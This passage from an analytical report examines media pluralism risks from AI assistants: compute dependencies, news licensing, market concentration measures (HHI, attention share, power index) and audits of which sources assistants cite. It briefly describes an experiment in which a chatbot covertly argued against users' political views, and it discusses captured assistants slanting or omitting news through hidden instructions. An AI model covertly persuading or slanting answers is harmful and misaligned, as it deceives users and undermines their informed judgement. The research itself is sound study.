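One of Anthropic's other suppliers is SpaceXAI, the current form of Elon Musk's xAI. Two agreements with SpaceX would cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's entire bill for computing and infrastructure averaged about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX through a special class of shares, according to the investment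 platform Webull. If SpaceX ended the agreements, Anthropic would have three months to replace a large amount of computing power, a risk that does not appear in a list of Anthropic's shareholders.

Google needs a different kind of entry because it does most things itself. It trains the Gemini models, designs chips, runs a cloud business and produces AI Overviews. Outsiders can look for contracts between companies, but a firm that owns several layers makes many of the equivalent decisions internally. Google also supplies computing to both OpenAI and Anthropic. If people in a country divided their questions equally among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they would be using three model providers that all rely to some extent on Google's infrastructure.

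For DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, the most important entries may be about the state. Dragomir points out that governments can capture newspapers through taxation, licensing, public contracts, litigation and selective enforcement, so an accurate list of owners may still miss the main influence on an outlet. The same is true of model providers everywhere, but matters most where courts and regulators are least independent of the government.

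### The market for licensed news

Publishers also supply content to AI companies. In December 2023, OpenAI announced a partnership with the German publisher Axel Springer that covered summaries of selected articles from Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt. An agreement with News Corp in May 2024 gave OpenAI access to current and archived content from News Corp's main titles. The Associated Press, the Financial Times, Le Monde, the Spanish group Prisa and The Atlantic have also reportedly made deals with AI companies.

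Most of the publishers in this market are large. Dragomir cites a 2026 study by Radsch and Montoya, which found that direct deals go mainly to publishers with well-known brands and the legal staff to negotiate. Local, regional, ethnic, indigenous and non-English-language outlets mostly have no such deals. The cost of negotiation is probably part of the reason. An AI company can get several major titles through one contract with News Corp, but it would have to negotiate separately with each of a hundred village newspapers to get much less text.

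AI companies may collect an outlet's articles without paying if it has no deal with them. The outlet can block their crawlers, but its reporting may then disappear from the answers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a system in 2025 that lets publishers charge crawlers for access instead. Licensing marketplaces can also represent many small outlets at once, though Radsch and Montoya worry that these intermediaries will become new tollbooths controlled by the largest technology companies. Other proposals include collective licensing, in which publishers bargain together, and a levy on AI companies to pay for journalism.

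It is harder to say whether licences narrow what people read. They bring money to newsrooms, and a national newspaper that hires more reporters may produce work that benefits everyone. An assistant might also rarely cite a publisher that its developer pays. But a company that has paid for one newspaper's archive has a reason to use it over a rival's. Dragomir compares the effect to patronage, since AI companies decide which publishers deserve payment and inclusion. The list of deals shows who could benefit, but finding out who does requires testing the assistants' answers.

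### What the publisher survey would ask

Because most contracts are confidential, Dragomir proposes a short, confidential survey of publishers every year. It would ask whether an outlet has:

- signed a licence directly with an AI company, or joined a marketplace;
- received requests from AI companies;
- blocked or allowed the main crawlers, changed its technical access rules, or detected crawlers on its site;
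- received visitors from assistants;
- found assistants using its work without proper credit;
- used AI tools in its own newsroom and adopted guidelines for them.

The regulator would classify outlets by size, place, language, type of owner and public-interest function, because a national total can be misleading. Suppose two large publishers, out of 100 outlets in a country, have 60% of the audience and the only licences. Licences then cover 60% of the country's news by audience but only 2% by outlet. Someone who saw only the audience figure would miss that almost every local newsroom is unlicensed.

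To protect commercial secrets, the regulator would publish only how many outlets fall into categories such as "no contact from AI companies", "contacted but no deal", "direct licence" and "blocked crawlers". An outlet can fall into more than one category. For example, a newspaper might license its archive to OpenAI and block everyone else, so the survey should record the answers separately for each AI company. Aggregation also protects publishers less in small countries. If a country has only two large newspapers, reporting that one of them has a direct licence won't hide much.

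Many small outlets will not know whether crawlers visit them. Dragomir includes "unable to monitor" among the categories so that the survey records this as a finding. He also suggests using public money to help small publishers collect the data, since otherwise the survey would mostly describe companies that can afford analysts.

### What providers disclose

Anthropic's voting structure and cloud contracts are public largely because it sold shares to the public. OpenAI had also filed to go public by June 2026, but confidentially (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). How a provider raises money can therefore determine whether researchers see who controls it.

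Even detailed filings are written for investors, who have more reason to ask whether Anthropic can pay Google than how much Romanian journalism is in Claude's training data. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act does require providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. Dragomir considers these summaries a useful start but too general to show the balance of sources or languages. He suggests that the EU's AI Office add categories for language, type of source and licensing status to the summary template.

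He also warns against treating publication as an achievement in itself. A provider could publish a long document about its model without saying who can change the system prompt. A shorter disclosure that named those people and recorded each change would be more useful for assessing capture risk.

### Seven plans without data

Dragomir sets out plans for applying the framework to the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Brazil, India and the Netherlands, but he collected no data for them. Each plan covers which bodies could contribute data, what the results might reveal and how feasible the work looks.

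The plans are most useful where they depart from a standard template. In Brazil, researchers would have to include news that people receive through WhatsApp and test how well models handle Portuguese. India would need separate tests across many languages and regions. German researchers would ask whether assistants make regional journalism more or less visible. The American plan could also help other countries, because many of the companies they depend on are based in the United States. However, American law addresses media pluralism less explicitly than European law does.

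Dragomir expects a regulator to spend the first year establishing a baseline, the second identifying trends and the third connecting the results to enforcement and funding. Nobody will know how many publishers would answer the survey or how much the whole exercise would cost until someone tries it.

### Can anyone score the layers fairly?

Dragomir wants people to interpret the indicators together. A government or newspaper will probably want a single number, as the Media Pluralism Monitor provides, and that requires weights. The choice can decide which country looks worse. Consider two hypothetical countries, with each layer scored from 0 (no risk) to 100:

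| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 40 | 65 |
| Interfaces | 30 | 70 |
| Alignment | 40 | 60 |
| Models | 90 | 40 |
| Compute | 90 | 40 |
| Average with equal weights | 58 | 55 |
| Average if training data, interfaces and alignment count double | 50 | 59 |

With equal weights, Country A has the higher risk. Dragomir thinks training data, interfaces and alignment affect pluralism directly. That is a good reason to give them more weight, but it doesn't determine how much more. In this example, the order reverses once each of them counts about 1.18 times as much as models or compute, and no evidence could show that a ratio of 1.1 is right and 1.3 is wrong.

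Weights can be less arbitrary within the interface layer, where researchers could weight assistants by how much people use them, as the Media Pluralism Monitor does with television and radio. If 80% of a country's chatbot users rely on one product, its failure to show sources should count for more than a small rival's. There is no similar measure for weighing cloud dependence against poor attribution.

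Adding up risk scores across layers can also count the same risk several times. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power, resells its models and competes with it. This one relationship could raise the scores for compute, models and interfaces, even though the concern in each case is the same company.

Missing data also make it hard to compare countries. If researchers coded missing information about alignment as high risk, as the Media Pluralism Monitor does with some missing figures, nearly every country would get the same very high score, because people in most of them use the same few providers. The score would put pressure on the providers but barely distinguish Portugal from Poland. It would be better to assess each provider once, then use national surveys to measure how much each country relies on it.

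Averaging the layer scores could also hide a severe weakness in one layer, as it can in the Media Pluralism Monitor. For example, five independent cloud suppliers would not protect users from a government that could rewrite an assistant's system prompt. Publishing only the worst layer's score avoids this problem, but the result then depends on a single measurement, which may be the least reliable one. The safest choice is to publish all five scores. Researchers who still want a ranking could calculate it under a wide range of weights and rank one country above another only if their order never changes. This rule would leave Country A and Country B unranked.

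## Measuring how concentrated the assistant market is

Researchers need market shares to weight assistants by how much people use them. Several companies publish these shares, but their figures differ widely. In 2026, ChatGPT's share was 38% in a count of which chatbots American adults use and 81% in a worldwide count of how often people open a chatbot.

### Top4 and HHI

Besides Top4, which the Media Pluralism Monitor uses, regulators often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). If s₁ is the percentage share of the largest firm, s₂ that of the next largest, and so on through all n firms, then:

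Top4 = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms have an HHI of 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 60% of a market adds 3,600 to the index, while six firms with 10% each add only 600 together. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

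Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) estimates how many people use each assistant through its app or website. By that count, ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. Digital Today (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's coverage of the report, puts the shares at the end of May at 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. Every other assistant had less than 5%.

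The three largest assistants contribute 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026 to the HHI. The smaller assistants share the remaining 15.6%, and because none reaches 5%, they can add at most about 75. The HHI is therefore between 3,026 and 3,101, roughly that of a market split equally among three firms. Top4 is between 84% and 89%.

These shares probably count some people more than once. ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, which implies a total of about 2.4 billion. Someone who uses all three presumably appears in that total three times.

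### Counting visits, sessions, time and survey answers

Another analytics company, Similarweb, counts visits to websites. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) gives Similarweb's figures as 53.7% for ChatGPT, 26.7% for Gemini, nearly 8% for Claude, 4% for DeepSeek and about 3% for Grok. These shares give an HHI of about 3,690 and a Top4 of 92%.

Twelve months earlier, ChatGPT had 77.6% of visits, Gemini 7.3% and DeepSeek 6%. The HHI was about 6,120 then and fell by two fifths over the year. Top4 fell only from about 94% to 92%, because most of what ChatGPT lost went to other companies in the top four. This is a weakness of the Media Pluralism Monitor's approach for this market, since anyone tracking only Top4 would have missed the biggest change.

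Counts of web visits leave out phone apps, as Epoch AI points out, and much of the use takes place there. The marketing agency Graphite adds app sessions to web visits. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that none of the five rivals in the comparison reached 10% in September 2026. These shares put the HHI between about 6,630 and 6,740, which is closer to a monopoly than to the market in Sensor Tower's figures.

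The sessions figure warrants caution. The comparison leaves out Copilot and Meta AI, which inflates everyone else's share. A web visit lasts until the user has been inactive for 30 minutes, while app sessions follow actual use of the app, so the two units differ. An earlier edition, Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, reported that 83% of use was in mobile apps but that the agency could not check the app data independently. Graphite's chief executive, who wrote the study, also disclosed a financial interest in showing that AI is large and growing.

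Measuring concentration by time spent gives a result in between. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that the average user spends about 215 minutes a month with ChatGPT, 120 with Claude and 100 with Gemini. Multiplying these figures by the numbers of users gives ChatGPT 71% of the total time spent with the three, Gemini 20% and Claude 9%. The HHI for these three alone is about 5,550, compared with 4,250 when each user counts equally.

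The lowest HHI comes from a survey. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of US adults say they ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These add up to 116% because many people use several. Scaling them to total 100% gives ChatGPT a 38% share and the market an HHI of 2,310.

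| What is counted | ChatGPT's share | Top4 | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults who ever use each chatbot, February 2026 | 38% | 85% | 2,310 |
| Users worldwide, May 2026 | 46% | 84–89% | 3,030–3,100 |
| Web visits worldwide, mid-2026 | 54% | 92% | 3,690 |
| Time spent with the three largest, mid-2026 | 71% | – | 5,550 |
| Web and app sessions with six chatbots, September 2026 | 81% | 92–100% | 6,630–6,740 |

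The market is highly concentrated on every row of the table, but the degree of concentration is much less certain, since the HHI almost triples from the top row to the bottom. Some of the spread comes from differences in date, country and the list of products, but much of it seems to reflect real differences in how much people use each assistant. ChatGPT's users spend more time with it than other people spend with its rivals, so a count of people understates the share of questions OpenAI answers.

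A smaller assistant's market share can vary widely depending on the measure. Fortune (2026) reports data from the app analytics firm Apptopia showing Grok with 15.2% of the app market, whereas Similarweb puts it at about 3% of web visits. DeepSeek has less than 5% of users in Sensor Tower's figures, yet it is one of three assistants that together account for nearly 90% of the time people spend in assistant apps. Claude is not among those three, probably because so many of its users use its website instead.

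None of these figures measures news use, and someone may use ChatGPT all day to write code without ever asking it about the news. The Reuters Institute does not split its 2026 figures on news use by assistant. Its 2025 survey ranked ChatGPT first, Gemini second and Meta's assistant third, according to The Star's *Poll finds public turning to AI bots for news updates* (2025). Referral data suggests that shares for news may be quite different from shares for other uses. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?*, a blog post by locaihost_data (2026), uses Similarweb data for September 2026 and finds that ChatGPT sends 83.5% of the chatbot visitors who arrive at a typical university website but only 39.6% of those who arrive at news sites. However, these figures count clicks, and an assistant that shows more links will send more visitors even if it answers fewer questions.

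AI Overviews are missing too, because people see them inside Google Search. They appear on more than 43% of US searches, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). In a Pew survey, 60% of US adults said they ever read AI summaries. A rough test is to assume that nearly all of them read Google's and add that 60% to Gemini's 24%. Google would then have 48% of all mentions and ChatGPT 25%. The HHI would rise to about 3,100, and Google would replace ChatGPT as the market leader.

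### Measures built for opinion

A Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for assistants treats them as a separate market, so it leaves out people's other sources of information. Two people who each use ChatGPT for an hour a week count the same, even if one also reads three newspapers and the other has no other source of news. That difference matters more for pluralism than how usage is split between ChatGPT and Gemini.

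The economist Andrea Prat proposed a measure that begins with each person's whole news diet. As Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, explains, existing indices add up market shares across platforms such as television and newspapers without any theory of how to combine them. He combines them person by person instead. If someone follows four sources, each gets a quarter of that person's attention. A source's attention share is the average over the whole population:

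attention share of source j = (1/N) × the sum, over everyone who follows j, of 1/(number of sources that person follows)

Here N is the number of people, including those who don't follow the source. *Where Do People Get Their News?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) gives an example of how attention share differs from reach and market share. A third of voters watch only one television channel, another third follow the rival channel and a newspaper, and the rest follow a second newspaper and two websites. Each of the six sources reaches a third of voters and has half the market on its own platform. But the first channel has an attention share of 1/3 and each website only 1/9, because the channel's viewers follow no other source, while the websites' readers follow three.

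Prat then asks how much damage a source could do at worst. Suppose an owner wants candidate A to win, while a share s of voters would choose candidate B if all reporting were honest. Voters are naive, meaning that they take what they hear at face value and don't suspect the owner. If the captured source has attention share a, it wins over that fraction of B's supporters, and B is left with (1 − a) × s of the vote. A can still draw level as long as this is no more than one half. The largest honest vote for B that the owner can overcome is therefore 1/(2(1 − a)). Subtracting A's honest vote from that gives the lead that the owner can erase:

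media power index = a/(1 − a)

A source with 10% of attention can close a gap of 11 points, and one with a third can close a gap of 50. At one half or more, the index reaches its maximum of 100%, and the owner can decide any election. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) presents these figures as upper bounds that hold under a range of assumptions about voters, not as forecasts.

The power index is lower when fewer voters are naive. Kennedy and Prat applied the method to survey data from 36 countries and found that every country had at least one media organisation with an attention share of 8% or more. An 8% share gives a power index of 8.7% if all voters are naive. If only a quarter are naive, the effective share falls to 2%, and the organisation can close a gap of about 2 points by moving 1% of the vote, according to Columbia Business School's summary of the work.

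Ofcom, the British communications regulator, uses a simpler measure called the share of references. It asks people which news sources they use and how often, then divides each source's mentions, weighted by frequency, by the total for all sources. Ofcom's *Measurement framework for media plurality* (2015) treats consumption as the best starting point, because the number of sources available does not show how much people use them. When the owner of the Daily Mail bought the i newspaper, Ofcom calculated that the group's share of references would rise from 3.57% to 3.63%, according to its *Measuring media plurality*. In 2020 it advised the government that this increase was too small to reduce plurality meaningfully.

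Share of references gives more weight to people who use many sources. Someone who names ten sources counts ten times as much as someone who relies on a single assistant. Prat's measure counts each person equally, so it is better at detecting people who depend on one source.

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 sets a fixed limit on audience share. It presumes that a company has dominant power over opinion if its television channels average 30% of the audience over a year. The limit falls to 25% if the company also dominates a related media market, or if its activities there give it as much influence as a 30% audience would. A company above the limit may not add channels and may have to sell some or give airtime to others.

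Applying a television threshold to other media requires converting their use into an equivalent television audience. In 2006 the German commission on media concentration blocked the publisher Axel Springer from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. It had converted the readership of Springer's newspapers into television audience and arrived at an audience share of about 42%. Courts later held the decision unlawful. A regulator that tried this with assistants would first have to decide how much television viewing to treat as equivalent to one answer on a topic such as pensions.

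The choice of denominator would matter even more. ChatGPT has well over 30% of the assistant market on every count in the table, but far less than 30% of all news consumption. In the Reuters Institute's figures, a chatbot is the main news source for 1% of people, and another 9% use one weekly. If the first group get all their news from chatbots and the second give them a fifth of their attention, all chatbots together would have an attention share of roughly 2.8%, and a company that controlled them all would have a power index of only about 3%. The one-fifth is a guess, and the estimate leaves out AI summaries in search. Still, it suggests that in most countries the largest broadcaster has more power over opinion than any chatbot.

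This could change quickly. If half the population got half its news from assistants, and one provider had half of that use, its attention share would be 12.5%, higher than the 8% that Kennedy and Prat found in every country.

### The assistant as a source and as a conduit

Ofcom has already faced the question of whether reading a BBC article in the Apple News app should count for Apple or for the BBC. Its survey leaves that to each respondent, and some name both. Media Reform Coalition, a campaign group, objected in 2015 that counting digital intermediaries risks counting the same news twice. Ofcom's published figures still list intermediaries alongside news producers, although Meta and Google mostly carry other people's journalism. According to Ofcom, the BBC reaches 67% of UK adults, Meta 39%, and Google and ITV 34% each.

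Three imaginary people differ in how much they rely on an assistant for news. Ana gets all her news from an assistant. Ben watches only the public broadcaster. Clara uses the assistant, the broadcaster and a newspaper equally often.

If the assistant counts as a source in its own right, it has all of Ana's attention, none of Ben's and a third of Clara's. Its attention share is (1 + 0 + 1/3)/3, or 44%.

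Suppose instead that the assistant counts only as a conduit, so the attention it receives is credited to the outlets it cites. Half of its citations go to Clara's newspaper and half to a foreign website. It never cites the broadcaster. This is plausible, since IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, an analysis of British news questions, found the Guardian in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and the BBC in none.

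| | Share of references | Attention share (source) | Power index (source) | Attention share (conduit) | Power index (conduit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | 40% | 44% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Broadcaster | 40% | 44% | 80% | 44% | 80% |
| Newspaper | 20% | 11% | 12.5% | 33% | 50% |
| Foreign website | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 29% |

The power figures don't add up to 100% because each assumes that only one source is captured. Under the conduit method, the newspaper's attention share triples, although only Clara reads it directly. The method also drops the assistant from the table, even though the assistant chose the newspaper, left out the broadcaster and wrote every sentence Ana read.

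The conduit column shows whose reporting reaches the public and which newsroom's closure or capture would do the most damage. The source column is the right one for assessing the capture of a model provider, since a captured assistant could distort material from every outlet it uses. Adding the columns together would count the same attention twice. Ofcom takes a similar view of online intermediaries, and would ideally collect separate figures on how much people consume of each publisher's work and how often they use each intermediary to reach news.

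The conduit column also depends on citations, and many answers have none. Similarweb found citations in answers to only about 6.8% of US ChatGPT prompts in May 2026. That figure covers prompts of every kind, including requests to draft emails, so the rate for news is probably higher. When an assistant answers from its training data alone, nobody outside the company can divide the user's attention among the outlets whose articles it learned from.

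### Several products on one model

Suppose Ben switches from the broadcaster to an assistant with a different name from Ana's. Ana's assistant still has 44% of attention, Ben's has 33%, and the broadcaster and the newspaper have 11% each. But if both assistants run on the same model, that model's provider has 78%. Since this is more than half, the provider's power index is 100%.

The same adjustment can change an HHI considerably. Merging two shares, a and b, raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. If Copilot ran entirely on the OpenAI models that Microsoft licenses, merging its 15% in the Pew figures with ChatGPT's 38% would raise the HHI from 2,310 to about 3,420.

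Counting products that share a model as one gives an upper limit on market concentration, because those products can still differ. Each company writes its own system prompt and can choose its own search index. Tampering with a model's alignment training would affect every product built on it, but rewriting one company's system prompt would affect only that company's product. A monitor should therefore publish market shares both by product and by model. Calculating shares by model requires knowing which model each product uses, and companies can change this without telling users.

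### Does attention equal influence?

Prat's upper bound assumes that naive voters believe whatever they are told. Experiments from 2026 indicate how close assistants come to that level of influence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. On this evidence, a minute of attention to an assistant could influence a person more than a minute with almost any human advocate.

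Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a captured assistant in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment, which had 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

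Attention share doesn't measure how much an assistant changes opinion. An assistant with half of a country's attention has a power index of 100% whether its answers shift opinion by 1 point or by 21. The results also suggest that anyone who captures a provider would struggle to shift opinion unnoticed, because the method users are least likely to notice had little effect. Open advocacy worked, but users could recognise it and journalists could report it.

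Hidden slant may still be harmful. The covert chatbot argued a case on a single policy, which people could also learn about from friends, newspapers and their own bank statements. A captured assistant might instead never mention a corruption case. A one-point shift is also enough to decide a close referendum. For now, the power index is best read as an upper limit. Real influence is probably well below it for hidden slant on familiar issues, but nobody has a comparable figure for omissions.

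### Is competition protection enough?

One could accept all these measurements and still think the market will solve the problem. ChatGPT lost more than 20 percentage points of web visits in a year without regulatory intervention. Users can switch assistants easily, and many already use more than one. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* quotes an Apptopia executive who considers the growing use of several apps the measure to watch. People also still use other media. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* (2026) cites a 95% overlap between the users of ChatGPT and Google. A provider that slanted its answers would have to deceive people who could check elsewhere, and it would lose customers if they found out.

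There is some evidence that customers will leave an assistant over its developer's ties to a government. In early 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War, and Anthropic declined a partnership with the Pentagon. Huang reports that ChatGPT uninstalls in the United States rose to roughly 200% above their average in the week of 9–15 March. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude.

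But these users were reacting to a contract they had read about in the news. They would not react to a hidden instruction to play down a minister's scandal, because they would not know about it. The reaction was also limited, since ChatGPT regained its lead in downloads on 6 March and reached a billion monthly app users in May.

Defaults weaken the argument further. Gemini gained most of the share of web visits that ChatGPT lost, and Similarweb attributes Gemini's growth to products Google already owns, such as Search, Android and Workspace. Meta AI is growing quickly inside apps that billions of people already use. AI Overviews have kept spreading because they appear unprompted, while Google's AI Mode, which users have to choose, has levelled off. Much of the fall in the HHI therefore reflects Google's ability to put its assistant in front of people, and a company can gain users this way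 without first earning their trust in its answers.

Using several assistants may also provide less of a check than it seems. The same Apptopia executive says that people are building routines around "specific products for specific use cases", which might mean using Claude for code and ChatGPT for everything else, including the news. Even someone who asks two assistants the same question gains little if both run on the same model, or if different models give much the same answer. The overlap with Google is weak evidence that people check assistants' answers, because nearly everyone online uses Google and its results page now often begins with an AI answer.

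Competition probably protects people against a provider that becomes openly partisan, as long as they have an alternative. It protects them much less against slant they can't see, because that requires someone to compare the assistants' answers and publish the results. Other media are the stronger safeguard at present, since chatbots account for only a few per cent of the attention the public gives to news. That safeguard will weaken if assistants take readers and revenue from the newsrooms that would expose a captured provider.

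## Measuring which news sources assistants show

Researchers who compare assistants' answers have started with the outlets the answers cite, which are the easiest part to count. In a source audit, they ask several assistants a fixed set of questions and record every source that appears in the answers.

### How a source audit works

The Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC), which also published Dragomir's framework, describes its procedure in *Mapping Information Pluralism on AI Systems*. Including the final calculation, an audit of this kind has six steps:

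1. List the country's news outlets, including local, investigative and minority-language ones. Without a list, researchers would notice that the BBC was missing but not that a village newspaper was.
2. Fix a set of questions, such as "what did parliament decide yesterday?" or "which newspapers can I trust?"
3. Put them to each assistant in different wordings, in English and the local language, and from different internet addresses.
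4. Archive every answer with its date, its links and a note of whether the assistant searched the web.
5. Record each source and its role. The assistant may have used it for information, recommended it or warned against it.
6. Divide each outlet's citations by the total number of citations to get its share.

Some researchers use a different count in the last step, which gives very different results. For example, IPPR's 58% for the Guardian is the share of ChatGPT's answers that cited it, whereas MJRC would report the Guardian's share of all citations. If every answer cited 13 sources, an outlet cited once in every answer would have less than 8% of all citations.

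In a small Swiss audit, *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025) wrote 84 questions about current events and put each to ChatGPT twice in German and twice in French. The 336 answers contained 1,730 links to 429 websites. Only 22% of the links went to Swiss sources, although 37 of the 84 questions were explicitly about Switzerland. For those 37 questions, the share was 54%. Asked what the Swiss army would get more money for, ChatGPT cited Reuters, the Associated Press, the Financial Times, the Independent and a British trade website.

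Perplexity, an AI search service, did better on the Swiss questions, with about 74% Swiss sources. But across all questions, the French ones mostly returned sources from France, and the German ones returned many from Germany. A small country that shares its languages with large neighbours can lose its own press this way without anyone intending it.

### What ten assistants cite about Hungary and Romania

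MJRC's *AI Information Map* applies the method to ten assistants, one country at a time. MJRC has published editions for Romania, Spain and Hungary and plans seven more. Each assistant gets 20 questions about politics, the economy, rights, local life and the media. The researchers used only the free versions.

| | Hungary | Romania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main collection period | June 2025 – April 2026 | January 2025 – March 2026 |
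| Phrasings of each question | about 8,000 | about 10,000 |
| Archived answers | about 320,000 | about 360,000 |
| Internet addresses | 30 | 61 |
| Most-cited source | EU institutions, 4.7% | European Commission, 4.0% |
| Second | Reuters, 3.7% | OECD, 3.9% |
| Third | Wikipedia, 2.7% | Romania Insider, 3.4% |

Telex is the most-cited Hungarian newsroom, in fourth place with 2.4%. Romania Insider is a small English-language website with a few hundred thousand readers a month, yet it ranks ahead of every Romanian-language newsroom.

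These figures are less certain than the size of the archives suggests. The Hungarian shares are based on 5,621 coded records, made up of 4,435 citations and 1,186 verdicts on whether to trust an outlet. The records come from 400 answers, about one in 800 of those archived. That total would match coding one answer for each combination of the ten assistants, 20 questions and two languages. MJRC used thousands of phrasings so that no single wording could drive a result, but this will do little to make the published shares more reliable until the researchers code more of the archive.

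Small differences in rank therefore mean little. The Hungarian news site 24.hu is ahead of Daily News Hungary by 1.8% to 1.7%, a difference of about four citations. MJRC reports that the Russian state agency TASS is the third most-cited source in the Chinese assistant DeepSeek's answers about Hungary. TASS's 1.6% share is about six of DeepSeek's roughly 390 citations, and three other outlets have the same share. In the Romanian edition, ChatGPT's top six sources each have 7.1%, or one fourteenth, which suggests that ChatGPT showed only 14 sources and each of the six appeared once. MJRC warns that these shares are volatile.

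The top of the Hungarian ranking also depends on what MJRC counts as one source. MJRC groups the websites of the European Commission, the Council, the Parliament and the EU's agencies as one entry. If those citations had come equally from five EU websites and MJRC had counted each site separately, each would have about 0.9%, Reuters would be first, and no EU site would make the top ten. The Romanian edition lists some EU websites separately, such as the education network Eurydice, so the two countries' EU figures are not directly comparable.

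Combining the EU sites shows how much of the sourcing on Hungary comes from the EU, while separating them allows a fairer comparison with individual newspapers. To assess capture, researchers would want a third count that combines newspapers with the same owner. MJRC plans to classify the outlets by type, including whether they are state-held or captured, but has not yet applied this to the Hungarian data.

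The sources cited vary far more between assistants than between the two countries. EU institutions and Reuters supply 31% of ChatGPT's citations about Hungary. ChatGPT's 40 coded answers draw on only 138 outlets, compared with 518 in the same number of answers from the French assistant Mistral Vibe. Google's AI Overviews cite Telex most often, and Gemini's top source is Google's own websites.

The language of the question matters about as much. MJRC found that Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of the citations for questions in Hungarian and 3.7% for questions in English. The share from English-language titles about Hungary, such as Daily News Hungary, rose from 2.2% for questions in Hungarian to 7.5% for those in English. In Romania, the news channel Digi24 is the top source for questions in Romanian but is not in the top ten for questions in English. A foreign journalist or diplomat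 who asks in English will therefore mostly get information about these countries from international institutions, news agencies and a few outlets that write for foreigners.

### Verdicts without evidence

Some of the 20 questions are about which outlets to trust or avoid. In Hungary, 28.4% of the assistants' verdicts on outlets came with a link or citation that a user could check. Copilot provided one for 71% of its verdicts, Claude for 3% and ChatGPT for none.

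| Verdicts that came with evidence | Hungary | Romania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations | 34.9% | 38–40% |
| Warnings to be careful | 16.1% | 43% |
| Labels of disinformation | 15.5% | 17% |

In the Hungarian edition, MJRC emphasises that assistants gave evidence for praise about twice as often as for warnings. In Romania, however, they gave evidence for ordinary warnings slightly more often than for recommendations. In both countries, they usually gave no evidence for the most serious accusation, spreading disinformation. The Hungarian figure is based on 103 labels, about 16 of which had a source.

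Assistants also cite outlets they warn against. Seven of the ten assistants advised caution about Index.hu, a large Hungarian news site, because of its change of ownership. Index.hu was still the tenth most-cited source, and 47 of its 50 citations were in answers to questions in Hungarian. A reader who asks about pensions and gets an answer based on Index.hu won't see the warning unless they also ask which outlets to trust.

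### Measuring how widely an assistant cites

An assistant can give many citations that come from only a few outlets. Suppose three assistants each give 20 citations in their answers about the retirement vote. Assistant A cites a news agency 14 times and three newspapers twice each. Assistant B cites four outlets three times each and four others twice each. Assistant C cites the agency 13 times and seven newspapers once each.

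The simplest measure is outlets per citation, the number of different outlets divided by the number of citations. It is 4/20, or 0.2, for A and 8/20, or 0.4, for both B and C. But C is much closer to A than to B in practice, since most of its citations go to the same agency.

Entropy takes the shares into account. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the outlets' shares, written as fractions, and ln is the natural logarithm, then:

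entropy H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

effective number of sources = e^H

Entropy measures how hard it is to guess which outlet a randomly chosen citation comes from. It is zero if there is only one outlet, and ln n if n outlets have equal shares. Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it to a number of outlets. For A, entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94, and e^0.94 is 2.6. A's citations are as diverse as if it had cited 2.6 outlets equally often.

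Many studies use the Gini index instead, which economists use to measure income inequality. If xᵢ is the number of citations that outlet i receives and x̄ is the average, then:

Gini = (the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i and j) / (2n²x̄)

It is 0 if every outlet in the sample gets the same number of citations, and close to 1 if one outlet gets nearly all of them.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
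| Citations | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Different outlets | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Outlets per citation | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 2.06 | 1.33 |
| Effective number of sources | 2.6 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Gini index | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

C looks worse than A on the Gini index, even though C cites the agency less and shows more newspapers. The index only compares outlets that appear at least once, so each additional newspaper cited only once makes the distribution look more unequal. The effective number of sources ranks the three assistants more sensibly and is probably the best single figure to publish in an audit.

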